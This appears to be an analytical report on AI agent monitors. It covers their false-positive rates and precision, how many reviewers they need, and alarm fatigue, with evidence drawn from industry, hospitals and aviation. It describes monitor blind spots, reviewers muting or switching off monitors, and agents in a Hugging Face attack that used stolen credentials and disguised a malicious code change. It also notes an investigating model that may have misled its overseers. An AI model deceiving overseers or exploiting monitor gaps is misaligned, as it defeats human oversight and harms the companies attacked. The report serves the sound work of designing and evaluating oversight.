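One developer reports that their agent monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of comparable harmless ones, largely because its rules reacted to ordinary administrative actions such as running a command with elevated privileges. One rule fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones. When the developer stopped three such rules from blocking sessions, the monitor blocked 9.1% of the harmful sessions and 4.7% of the harmless ones.

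| Version of the monitor | Likelihood ratio of a block | Precision if 10 of 122 runs are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1.02 | 8.4% |
| After the change | 1.9 | 15% |

Choosing runs at random would give a precision of 8.2%, so the original monitor's blocks gave almost no information about which runs were harmful. The changed monitor is better but still misses more than 90% of harmful sessions. These unreplicated results come from one person, who has a business in the field and admits that an accompanying paper gives two conflicting versions of the figures. The results show that a monitor can fail in this way but don't establish that monitors usually do.

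The two kinds of run differ mostly in whom the agent attacks and whether it had permission. AISI discovered its incident when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The route the data took triggered the alert, rather than the hacking technique. Staff then sorted the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI is now restricting internet access in these exercises more tightly. This should also make monitoring easier, because contact with an unlisted target would be suspicious whatever commands the agent used.

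A list of permitted tools is less useful than a list of permitted targets. When the same developer gave the monitor an accurate list of the tools each agent was allowed to use, the false-positive rate fell from 42% to zero, but the miss rate rose from 26% to 100%, because all 54 harmful sessions used only permitted tools.

Developers should also measure the false-positive rate for hacking tests separately. Suppose such tests produce 1% of the invented company's transcripts, or 2,000 a day, and the monitor flags half of them. That would be 1,000 false flags a day, five times as many as from all the company's other work. The easiest way to improve the overall rate would be to stop monitoring the tests, but the company would then miss the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

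### Who decides that a flag was false

All these rates depend on someone labelling transcripts as harmful or harmless, and the right label often depends on whether the user permitted the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and two careful reviewers could label that case differently.

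A written guide can make reviewers' labels more consistent, but it may also lead them all to make the same mistakes. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of security rules for coding agents, two people labeled rules using the same guide. The study treats their high agreement as evidence that others could reproduce the labels, not that the guide draws the boundary in the right place. If a guide at OpenAI had treated all scanning by hacking tests as permitted, it would have led every reviewer to label the correct alert of 27 June a false positive.

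Small labelling errors distort measured precision much more than they distort the measured false-positive rate. Suppose the invented company's reviewers recognise every real case but wrongly label 2% of the false flags as real. They would count four false flags a day as real, in addition to the 1.8 real cases. Measured precision would be 2.9%, more than three times the true figure, while the measured false-positive rate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.098%. A second reviewer who rechecks only the flags labelled real, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons, could remove most of this error with little extra work.

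Precision also depends on how serious a case must be to count as real. When Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it had a model rate how severe the harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A lower bar for severity would have given higher percentages for the same flags. Separate ratings let readers apply their own definition of a real case, although a model's ratings need checking against human ones.

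A flag on harmless activity can still be useful. For example, it might reveal that an agent holds a credential it doesn't need, or that its instructions don't specify which database it may change. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that security researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. If ten of the invented company's 200 false flags each day led to such a repair, about 6% of all flags would be worth a reviewer's time, even though only 0.9% were real. The company should report the two percentages separately, because counting repairs as catches would inflate the monitor's precision.

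### Error rates on real traffic

Developers have published few error rates from agents doing real work, and most of the available figures measure something else.

| System | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 employee tool calls | False-positive rate |
| Auto mode at Gusto, a payroll software company | About 10% of sessions | Sessions with at least one block, right or wrong |
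| Anthropic's internal monitors | 0.1–0.2% of transcripts | Share flagged |
| OpenAI's internal coding monitor | 0.001–0.01% of runs | Share escalated for review |
| Anthropic's search of past transcripts | 1.9% of 481 million | Share flagged for closer review |

The 0.4% false-positive rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% if the calls are independent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If it assumed that all 10,000 calls were harmless, any correct blocks would have been counted as errors, and the true rate would be lower. If the sample included file reads and other actions that normally skip review, the rate among the actions the monitor reviews would be higher.

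Anthropic presents Gusto's 10% as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure can't show that without a count of how many blocks were correct. The 10% could be consistent with the 0.4%, since a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. If nearly all transcripts are harmless, the share flagged implies that the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.2%.

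Precision is unknown because people have read only 50 of the 100,000 flags. Counting the other 99,950 as false positives would cap precision at 0.05%, whatever they contained. Counting only the 50 would probably overstate precision, because the filters are supposed to select the most suspicious cases for people to read.

A random sample of flags, taken before any filtering, would avoid both errors, but it would have to be fairly large. If the true precision were 0.9%, as at the invented company, a sample of 50 flags would contain no real case 64% of the time. Sampling 50 flags a week for a year would yield about 23 real cases, enough to estimate precision as between roughly 0.6% and 1.3%.

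Searching old records justifies a different threshold from live monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Even if 1,000 of them came from real incidents, precision at that stage would be about 0.01%. Anthropic could accept such low precision because it used its own models for the closer review and nobody was waiting to stop a running agent. A live monitor that flagged the same 1.9% of the invented company's transcripts would produce about 3,800 flags a day.

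## How many staff a monitor needs

The number of reviewers a monitor needs depends on how many alerts it produces and how long each takes to review. Multiplying the two gives the staffing load, which is the average number of reviewers busy at any moment:

**staffing load = alerts per hour × hours per review**

The invented company sends every flag to a person, so its reviewers receive about 202 alerts a day, or 8.4 an hour. At 15 minutes each, the alerts take about 50 staff-hours a day, enough to keep 2.1 reviewers busy around the clock. Only 1.8 of the day's alerts are real, so reviewers work about 28 hours for each real case they find.

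### Why waits grow before reviewers are fully busy

Two reviewers on duty at all hours provide 48 staff-hours a day, about two and a half fewer than the work requires, so the backlog would grow by about ten flags a day. After a month, nearly 300 would be waiting, and a new flag at the back of the queue would wait about 37 hours, adding directly to the detection delay.

Three reviewers could keep up and would be busy 70% of the time. Some flags would still have to wait, because several may arrive within a few minutes of each other, and reviewers can't save up the time they spent idle earlier. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. For a single reviewer who is busy for a share *u* of the time, with random arrivals and random review times, it is:

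**mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × mean review time**

| Share of time busy | Mean wait with 15-minute reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 135 minutes |
| 95% | 285 minutes |
| 99% | About 25 hours |

Going from 80% to 95% means doing only 19% more work, but the wait becomes nearly five times as long.

Reviewers who share a queue do better, because a flag waits only when all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula, originally developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance of that happening. For a load of *a* and a team of *c* reviewers:

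**B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)**

**chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B)**

**mean wait = chance of waiting × mean review time ÷ (c − a)**

With three reviewers and a load of 2.1, B is about 5.17. The chance of waiting is 5.17 ÷ (1 + 2.10 + 2.21 + 5.17), or 49%, and the mean wait is about 8 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Flags waiting over 30 minutes |
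|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Almost certain | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |
| 3 | 70% | 49% | 8 minutes | 8% |
| 4 | 53% | 20% | 1.6 minutes | 0.4% |
| 5 | 42% | 7% | 0.4 minutes | Under 0.1% |

These waits end when the review begins, but OpenAI's 30-minute target for its most severe alerts also includes the time to reach a decision. By that standard, three reviewers would be late on about 28% of flags, and four would be late on 16%. Adding more reviewers could not bring this below 14%, because in this model 14% of reviews take longer than 30 minutes.

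If the number of flags doubled, the load would be 4.2 and three reviewers would fall behind by about 116 flags a day. Five reviewers would bring the mean wait back to 12 minutes, and six would bring it to about 3. Doubling both the team and the work therefore shortens the wait, because a larger team is less likely to have everyone busy at once.

### Bursts break the formula

The formulas assume that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any flag, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, a single reviewer's mean wait would be half the figure in the first table. If about 6% of reviews took three hours and the rest took 5 minutes, the average review would still take 15 minutes, but the mean wait for a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the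 time would be 250 minutes instead of 60.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because one cause can make hundreds of agents misbehave at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If the invented company's monitor flagged 700 related transcripts within an hour, reviewing them would take 175 staff-hours. The three reviewers have less than 22 spare hours a day, so clearing the backlog would take about eight days. An unrelated attack flagged just after the burst could wait more than two days before anyone looked at it.

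Software can reduce this problem by grouping related flags into one alert. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared an obvious feature to group by, the message board's location in Artifactory, and a simple text search for it found 1,196 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. But grouping can hide an unrelated attack that shares the same feature, so a reviewer should check several transcripts from a large group before closing it.

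### From seats to employees

Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. An employee on a 40-hour contract works perhaps 34 hours a week after holidays, illness and training, so each seat takes about five employees, and three seats take about fifteen.

If the same fifteen people all worked office hours on weekdays, they would still be busy about 70% of the time, and the company's weekly average would look no worse. But a flag raised just after 17:00 on a Friday would wait 64 hours, and about 540 flags would be waiting at 09:00 on Monday.

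Paging people at home is cheaper than having someone on shift all night, but it suits only a small number of severe alerts. At 8.4 alerts an hour, the person on call would have to work through the night.

### What industrial control rooms allow

Refineries and power stations have had guidance on this problem since at least 1999, when EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, first came out. ISA-18.2 is a US standard on the same subject, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) points out that EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it. The table gives the main load limits from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on both documents.

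| Measure for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

A flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives matching averages from the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, measured over at least 30 days: six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and twelve is the most an operator can manage. The EEMUA figures come from its third edition. In December 2024, PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* reported the release of the fourth, which may have changed them.

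The invented company's three reviewers each receive 2.8 alerts an hour, less than half the industrial target of six. If the company staffed to that target, it would put two reviewers on duty and they would fall behind, because a person who needs 15 minutes per alert can handle at most four an hour.

The target doesn't work as a queueing calculation even for control rooms. The IChemE Safety Centre explains it by assuming that an operator takes ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. One alarm every ten minutes would then keep the operator constantly busy, and two would be impossible. Operators can probably cope because they can do other work while waiting for the plant to respond. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the targets come largely from the experience of companies on the committees that wrote the guidance. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other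 industries to recalibrate the targets.

The separate limit for the busiest ten minutes is more useful to an AI developer. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there ordinarily received 300 to 400 alarms a day, but during one incident they received 8,500, at 12 a minute, or roughly 50 times the ordinary rate. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites a 1992 estimate that a major nuclear incident can produce 50 to 300 alarms a minute.

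A staffing method published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), tests a control room's staffing against the scenarios with the worst consequences and the heaviest workload. Under this method, people other than the operators handle time-consuming tasks, such as calling the emergency services. An AI developer could plan for a day when hundreds of agents misbehave together, and have someone who isn't reviewing alerts or stopping agents contact the affected companies.

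Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's networks, are a closer match because their staff investigate alerts rather than run a plant. But the number of alerts per analyst is meaningful only if we also know how long each alert takes and whether software removed duplicates before the count. An analyst with 100 grouped alerts a day may have far more work than one with 1,000 alerts that software mostly closes automatically.

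### What a thorough review costs

Fifteen minutes is enough only if the reviewer can go straight to the suspicious part of a transcript. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had to establish what the agents did and why, which took far longer. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them left just over 70,000 distinct messages and files.

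Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, even if they had done nothing else.

The investigators therefore relied on AI agents for most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript if the message-board analysis is included. The investigators also needed to run many agents at once, so OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits.

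The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while.

The investigators' model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They still concluded that they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI help.

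These costs are a poor guide to routine reviewing, because the investigators were reconstructing a whole incident. At $300 per transcript, the invented company would spend about $60,000 a day investigating all its alerts, or about $540 a day if it investigated only the real ones. It makes sense to save this kind of analysis for cases that a quicker review has found to be serious.

### Ways to reduce the load

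A developer that can't afford fifteen reviewers can send people fewer flags, have an AI model review flags first, or review only a sample. The table compares these options with hiring more staff. "Never seen" is the yearly number of harmful transcripts that the monitor reads but no person does. All figures are for reviewers who eventually read every flag sent to them.

| Option | Alerts a day | Staffing load | Harmful transcripts never seen |
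|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 202 | 2.1 | 73 |
| Higher threshold (0.01% false-positive rate) | 21 | 0.2 | 219 |
| Automated first review | 22 | 0.2 | 106 |
| Random quarter of flags | 50 | 0.5 | 566 |
| Fourth reviewer on duty | 202 | 2.1 | 73 |

The higher threshold produces fewer alerts, so the company can fill one seat instead of three, which frees about ten employees. The one reviewer on duty would be idle nearly 80% of the time, and the mean wait would be about 4 minutes, half the current wait with three reviewers. However, 146 more harmful transcripts a year would go unseen.

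Fixing the causes of repeated false flags can cost much less than paying people to review them. Siemens reports that 10 to 20 sources commonly produce most of a plant's alarms, sometimes as many as 80%. If a few harmless patterns caused 80% of the example company's false flags, correcting them would reduce the workload to about 0.4 reviewers. The company would have to test each correction against planted attacks, since an agent could hide misconduct in a pattern that the monitor now ignores.

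**Automated first review.** The example assumes that an AI model closes 90% of the false flags and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. Automated review sends people about as many alerts as the higher threshold does, but loses far fewer real cases because the model examines each flag again before closing it. The result depends on that 5%, which is hard to check. Only about one in 2,000 of the closed flags would be real, so a person who reread ten a day would find a real one about every 200 days. Planted tests would measure the error rate much faster. Wijk and colleagues' experience is a reason to run them even if the model's explanations look convincing.

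**Sampling.** Reviewing a random quarter of flags gives an unbiased estimate of precision, which makes it a good way to measure a monitor. But it is a poor way to stop attacks, because three-quarters of the real flags go unread. Anthropic, though, has too many flags for people to read them all. Its internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would require about 150 reviewers on duty around the clock, or some 750 employees in total. People review about 50 of them, which would take 12.5 hours at the same rate.

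A fourth reviewer would cut the mean wait from 8 minutes to under 2, at the cost of five more salaries. Faster reviews might stop more harmful attempts before they finish, but the monitor would still miss as many as before. Extra reviewers are therefore most useful when reviewers regularly get to flags too late.

Reviewing the most severe flags first can also shorten their wait without extra staff. Industrial guidance recommends giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If the invented company's three reviewers used the same split and always took the most severe flag next, the mean wait would fall from 8 minutes to under 3 for high-priority flags and rise to nearly 10 for low-priority ones. During a burst, a flag for a serious attack that the monitor had rated low priority could wait days for review.

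The company could also make each review faster. With 10-minute reviews, two reviewers would keep the mean wait to about 10 minutes, so the company would need about ten employees instead of fifteen. Siemens recommends showing plant operators an alarm's likely cause, its consequences and the right response. An alert about an agent could similarly show the suspicious action, the person responsible for the run, what the agent had permission to do and how to stop it. Telling reviewers to hurry without improving the alerts would probably lower the escalation rate.

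### Which load figures to report

The average number of alerts per reviewer-hour shows how much work each person on duty receives. The invented company had 202 alerts over 72 reviewer-hours, or 2.8 per hour. The report should also give the average review time, because a reviewer can handle 2.8 alerts an hour at 15 minutes each but not at 25, which would take 70 minutes. It should include the busiest hour too, since a monthly average can hide a burst.

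Backlog age is how long the oldest unreviewed flag has been waiting. The average wait for completed reviews can stay short while the backlog grows, especially if reviewers take the newest flags first. With only two reviewers, the invented company could review most flags quickly this way but never get to about ten a day.

The share of flags reviewed within the target time should count overdue flags as failures, even if nobody has opened them. If reviewers complete 150 of 202 flags and finish 147 of those on time, they meet the target for 98% of completed reviews but only 73% of all flags. The target time should depend on how quickly harm can follow a flagged action. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* applies this principle to industrial plants, where operators should have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse.

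Developers should report separately for nights and weekends how many reviewers are on duty and what share of items they review within the target time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators examine the review queues and incident logs directly, which would let them check all these figures against the original timestamps.

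## Why false alarms lead staff to ignore or disable a monitor

The interception rate holds only if reviewers treat the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. At the invented company, 99% of alerts are false, and staff in that position can protect their time in four ways.

| Response | What gets worse | What the company's figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Answering late | Response time and margin | A growing backlog |
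| Closing alerts unread | Escalation rate | A shorter queue and faster reviews |
| Raising the threshold | Catch rate | Fewer alerts and higher precision |
| Switching the monitor off | Coverage | No alerts at all |

Of the ways staff respond to false alarms, only answering alerts late makes the usual workload figures look worse. A manager who watches only the queue could mistake the other responses for improvements.

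Raising the threshold can be the right decision. At the invented company, cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the catch rate from 90% to 70%. If staff read every alert at the higher threshold but fewer than 78% of them at the lower one, they would see more harmful transcripts by raising it. The risk is that staff raise it just to get fewer alerts, and nobody measures how many more harmful transcripts the monitor misses.

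### Learned distrust

A reviewer at the hypothetical company sees about 111 false alerts for each real one, and 200 alerts in a row have a 17% chance of containing no real case. This experience suggests to reviewers that alerts hardly ever matter. Once they stop opening alerts, they also stop finding the real cases that would correct this impression.

In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so a busy shift could explain some of the link by producing both more alarms and slower responses.

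Psychologists distinguish between compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, assuming that all is well when it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* traces the distinction to work by Meyer in 2001 and 2004. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, even though in principle reliance should depend only on how often silence is right. If the same is true of agent monitors, a developer that accepts more false alarms to avoid misses may reduce reviewers' compliance and reliance as well as waste their time.

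### Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% or so responded either to every alarm or to none.

Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is usually a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who always responds is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Responding to only some alarms makes sense only if the person can tell which ones are more likely to be real.

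If reviewers at the invented company opened alerts at a rate equal to the monitor's precision, 0.9%, they would open about two of the 202 alerts a day and reach a real case about once every two months. This estimate extrapolates a laboratory result to a much lower precision, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't predict what reviewers would do.

### Interruptions and blocked work

Responding to alarms also takes time from other work. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reacting to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a cockpit experiment in which pilots who received more false alerts complied with alerts less and did better on their main task. People who ignore alarms may therefore get more done as long as none of the alarms are real.

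Alerts disrupt work more when a developer pages researchers and engineers, as OpenAI now does, than when it relies on dedicated reviewers, who have no other task to return to.

If a monitor can stop an agent, a false alarm also disrupts the people waiting for the agent's work. How much it disrupts them depends on what happens after the stop. In Claude Code, a blocked action usually leads to one retry. Anthropic writes that ending the session at every false positive would be a serious usability problem for long tasks, even at a rate of 0.4%. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions lets a user look at what triggered it and allow the model to continue. But when OpenAI's monitoring stops a conversation in an outside developer's application, OpenAI offers no general way to resume it. Users could therefore be much more likely to switch off one monitor than another with the same false-positive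 rate.

### When an alert is worth answering

Answering an alert pays if:

**precision × harm averted > cost of responding**

The harm averted is the average harm that responding to a real case would prevent. It is less than the total harm because some responses come too late.

At the invented company, a review takes 15 minutes, which costs $25 if an hour of staff time costs $100. With precision at 0.9%, reviewing every alert pays as long as responding to a real case prevents more than about $2,800 of harm. The theft of customer records or a model's weights would easily cause more harm than that. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to ignore alerts that are cheap to check.

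When alerts look alike, the rule gives the same result for each, so staff should respond to all of them or none. The minority in Bliss and colleagues' experiment who went to one extreme were using the right kind of strategy, though they could have picked the wrong extreme.

### Staff who bear the cost but not the harm

The company and its staff can apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose answering a real alert averts $500,000 of harm on average. At the company's precision, that works out to about $4,460 per alert, real or false. The team running the agents bears only 1% of that harm, because most of it falls on customers and the rest of the company. The team reviews the alerts itself, which costs it $25 per alert.

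Now suppose the company requires staff to pause the work whenever they can't settle an alert within 30 minutes. With three reviewers, about 28% of alerts would take longer than that. If each pause costs the team $2,000 in delays and wasted computing, the rule adds an average of $560 per alert.

| Per alert | Company | Team running the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $4,460 | $45 |
| Cost of review alone | $25 | $25 |
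| Cost of review and pauses | $585 | $585 |
| Better choice with review alone | Keep the monitor | Keep the monitor |
| Better choice with the pause rule | Keep the monitor | Switch it off |

Under the pause rule, a team that mildly favoured the monitor would now gain from disabling it. A faster response would avert more harm, but even doubling the benefit would raise the team's share only to $89. The company still gains about $3,900 per alert, so the rule may well be worth having, but the company should not let the team that pays for the pauses decide whether to turn the monitor off.

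OpenAI's actual rule is narrower because it covers only the highest-priority alerts. If 5% of the invented company's alerts were in that category and reviewers opened them immediately, between one and two alerts a day would still lead to a pause.

The rule also gives responders an easier way to avoid a pause. They can declare the alert false, which needs no special access and leaves the monitor running. A developer with such a rule should therefore have someone else recheck a sample of the alerts that staff closed as false shortly before the deadline.

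Monitoring uses computing power even when it raises no alarms. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A research team short of computing power would have a reason to want that computing power back.

Permission prompts can create the same conflict of incentives. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated watching over approval prompts, while the company considered skipping them too great a security and legal risk. This is a vendor's account of a customer that adopted its product, but the conflict is plausible.

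### Alarms that people switched off

Hospitals provide the best records of disabled alarms. In its 2013 alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cites an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical response. It warns that desensitised staff may turn alarms down, turn them off or set unsafe limits.

The Joint Commission's database lists 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. Someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm in 36 cases, and alarm settings were improper in 21. One event can have several causes, so the 36 and the 21 may overlap.

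The Joint Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. But hospitals report most events voluntarily, and the Commission warns readers not to use the reports to estimate how often such events happen. The counts also don't show how many of the 36 alarms were off because of earlier false alarms. Someone may instead have silenced an alarm during a procedure and forgotten to turn it back on.

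The link to false alarms is more explicit in testimony about the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. The rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that the crew kept the general alarm "inhibited", so it would not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, agreed that someone on the bridge had to decide whether to sound the alarm, and defended that arrangement. The evidence that false alarms were the reason comes mainly from the technician.

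The 2013 breach at Target, a US retailer, is weaker evidence of alarm fatigue. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Target's security software had raised alerts about the attackers' malware, but the company later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Press reports said staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. These accounts don't establish that false alarms had worn the team down. Like OpenAI's staff on 27 June, Target's team made the wrong decision about a correct alert, which can happen without fatigue.

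### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

False alarms don't always have this effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, and found that 47% were false. But at facilities with higher false-alert rates, controllers did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often.

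The most likely explanation is that controllers can notice a problem without the alert, because they watch the same aircraft on radar. They often acted before the alert sounded. But a reviewer at an AI developer usually learns about a run only because the monitor flagged it, and has no independent information to check the alert against.

The alerts were also much more reliable, with about half of them true, compared with one in 112 in the invented example. Many of the false ones may have been easy to understand, because two aircraft really were approaching each other, even if they would have passed safely. A controller can learn from such an alert, but when an agent monitor flags a harmless file name, the reviewer learns only to distrust the monitor.

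Estimates of the false-alert rate depend on the method and the place. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. This method could count a real alert as a nuisance because a controller ignored it. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system to be false. That precision of 0.6% is close to the invented company's, and Wickens and colleagues' result, found where 47% of alerts were false, may not hold when almost all of them are.

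### How people approve agents' actions

The direct evidence about AI agents comes mostly from users who approve an agent's actions, so applying it to staff who answer monitoring alerts is an inference. Those users asked for the work and want it finished, but a security responder may have no stake in it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it reported 93% in an earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because they see danger in the plan.

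Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it included a planted test, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline, which looks like fatigue, explains few of the failures. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179, 36 more than they did, and still missed 874. Most testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, perhaps because they were already used to approving prompts in other work or didn't understand the command. Shorter sessions alone would therefore help very little.

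Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often, and they may have been less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

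The same data cast doubt on using people as a backup for an automated monitor. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, testers refused only six (5%). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so that figure includes users who muted only some prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

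Smaller studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts didn't show what a command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

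Users who stop approving each action may still oversee the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some have probably moved from checking each action to watching the run and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Usage data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

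### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar change in 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' work to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

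The researchers think habituation under a growing workload fits the data best. They had no direct measure of code quality, so they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. I find the falling number of comments less convincing than they do. A reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections, so better code would also lead to fewer comments.

The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That could reflect a longer queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading. A monitoring team should record when each alert arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when it closes, to separate waiting time from reading time.

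### Signs that staff have stopped using a monitor

A developer can look for disuse directly instead of waiting for an incident.

| Sign | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Muted rules | Share of agent actions that a muted rule would have checked | One broad mute can matter more than 50 narrow ones |
| Monitor uptime | Share of agent actions taken while the monitor was running | Uptime by the clock hides outages at busy times |
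| Overrides | Share of dismissed alerts that a second reviewer judges real | Many overrides are correct |
| Alerts closed unopened | Share closed before anyone opened the transcript | Software may have closed duplicates |
| Response to planted alarms | Share that staff escalate within the target time | Staff may recognise the tests |

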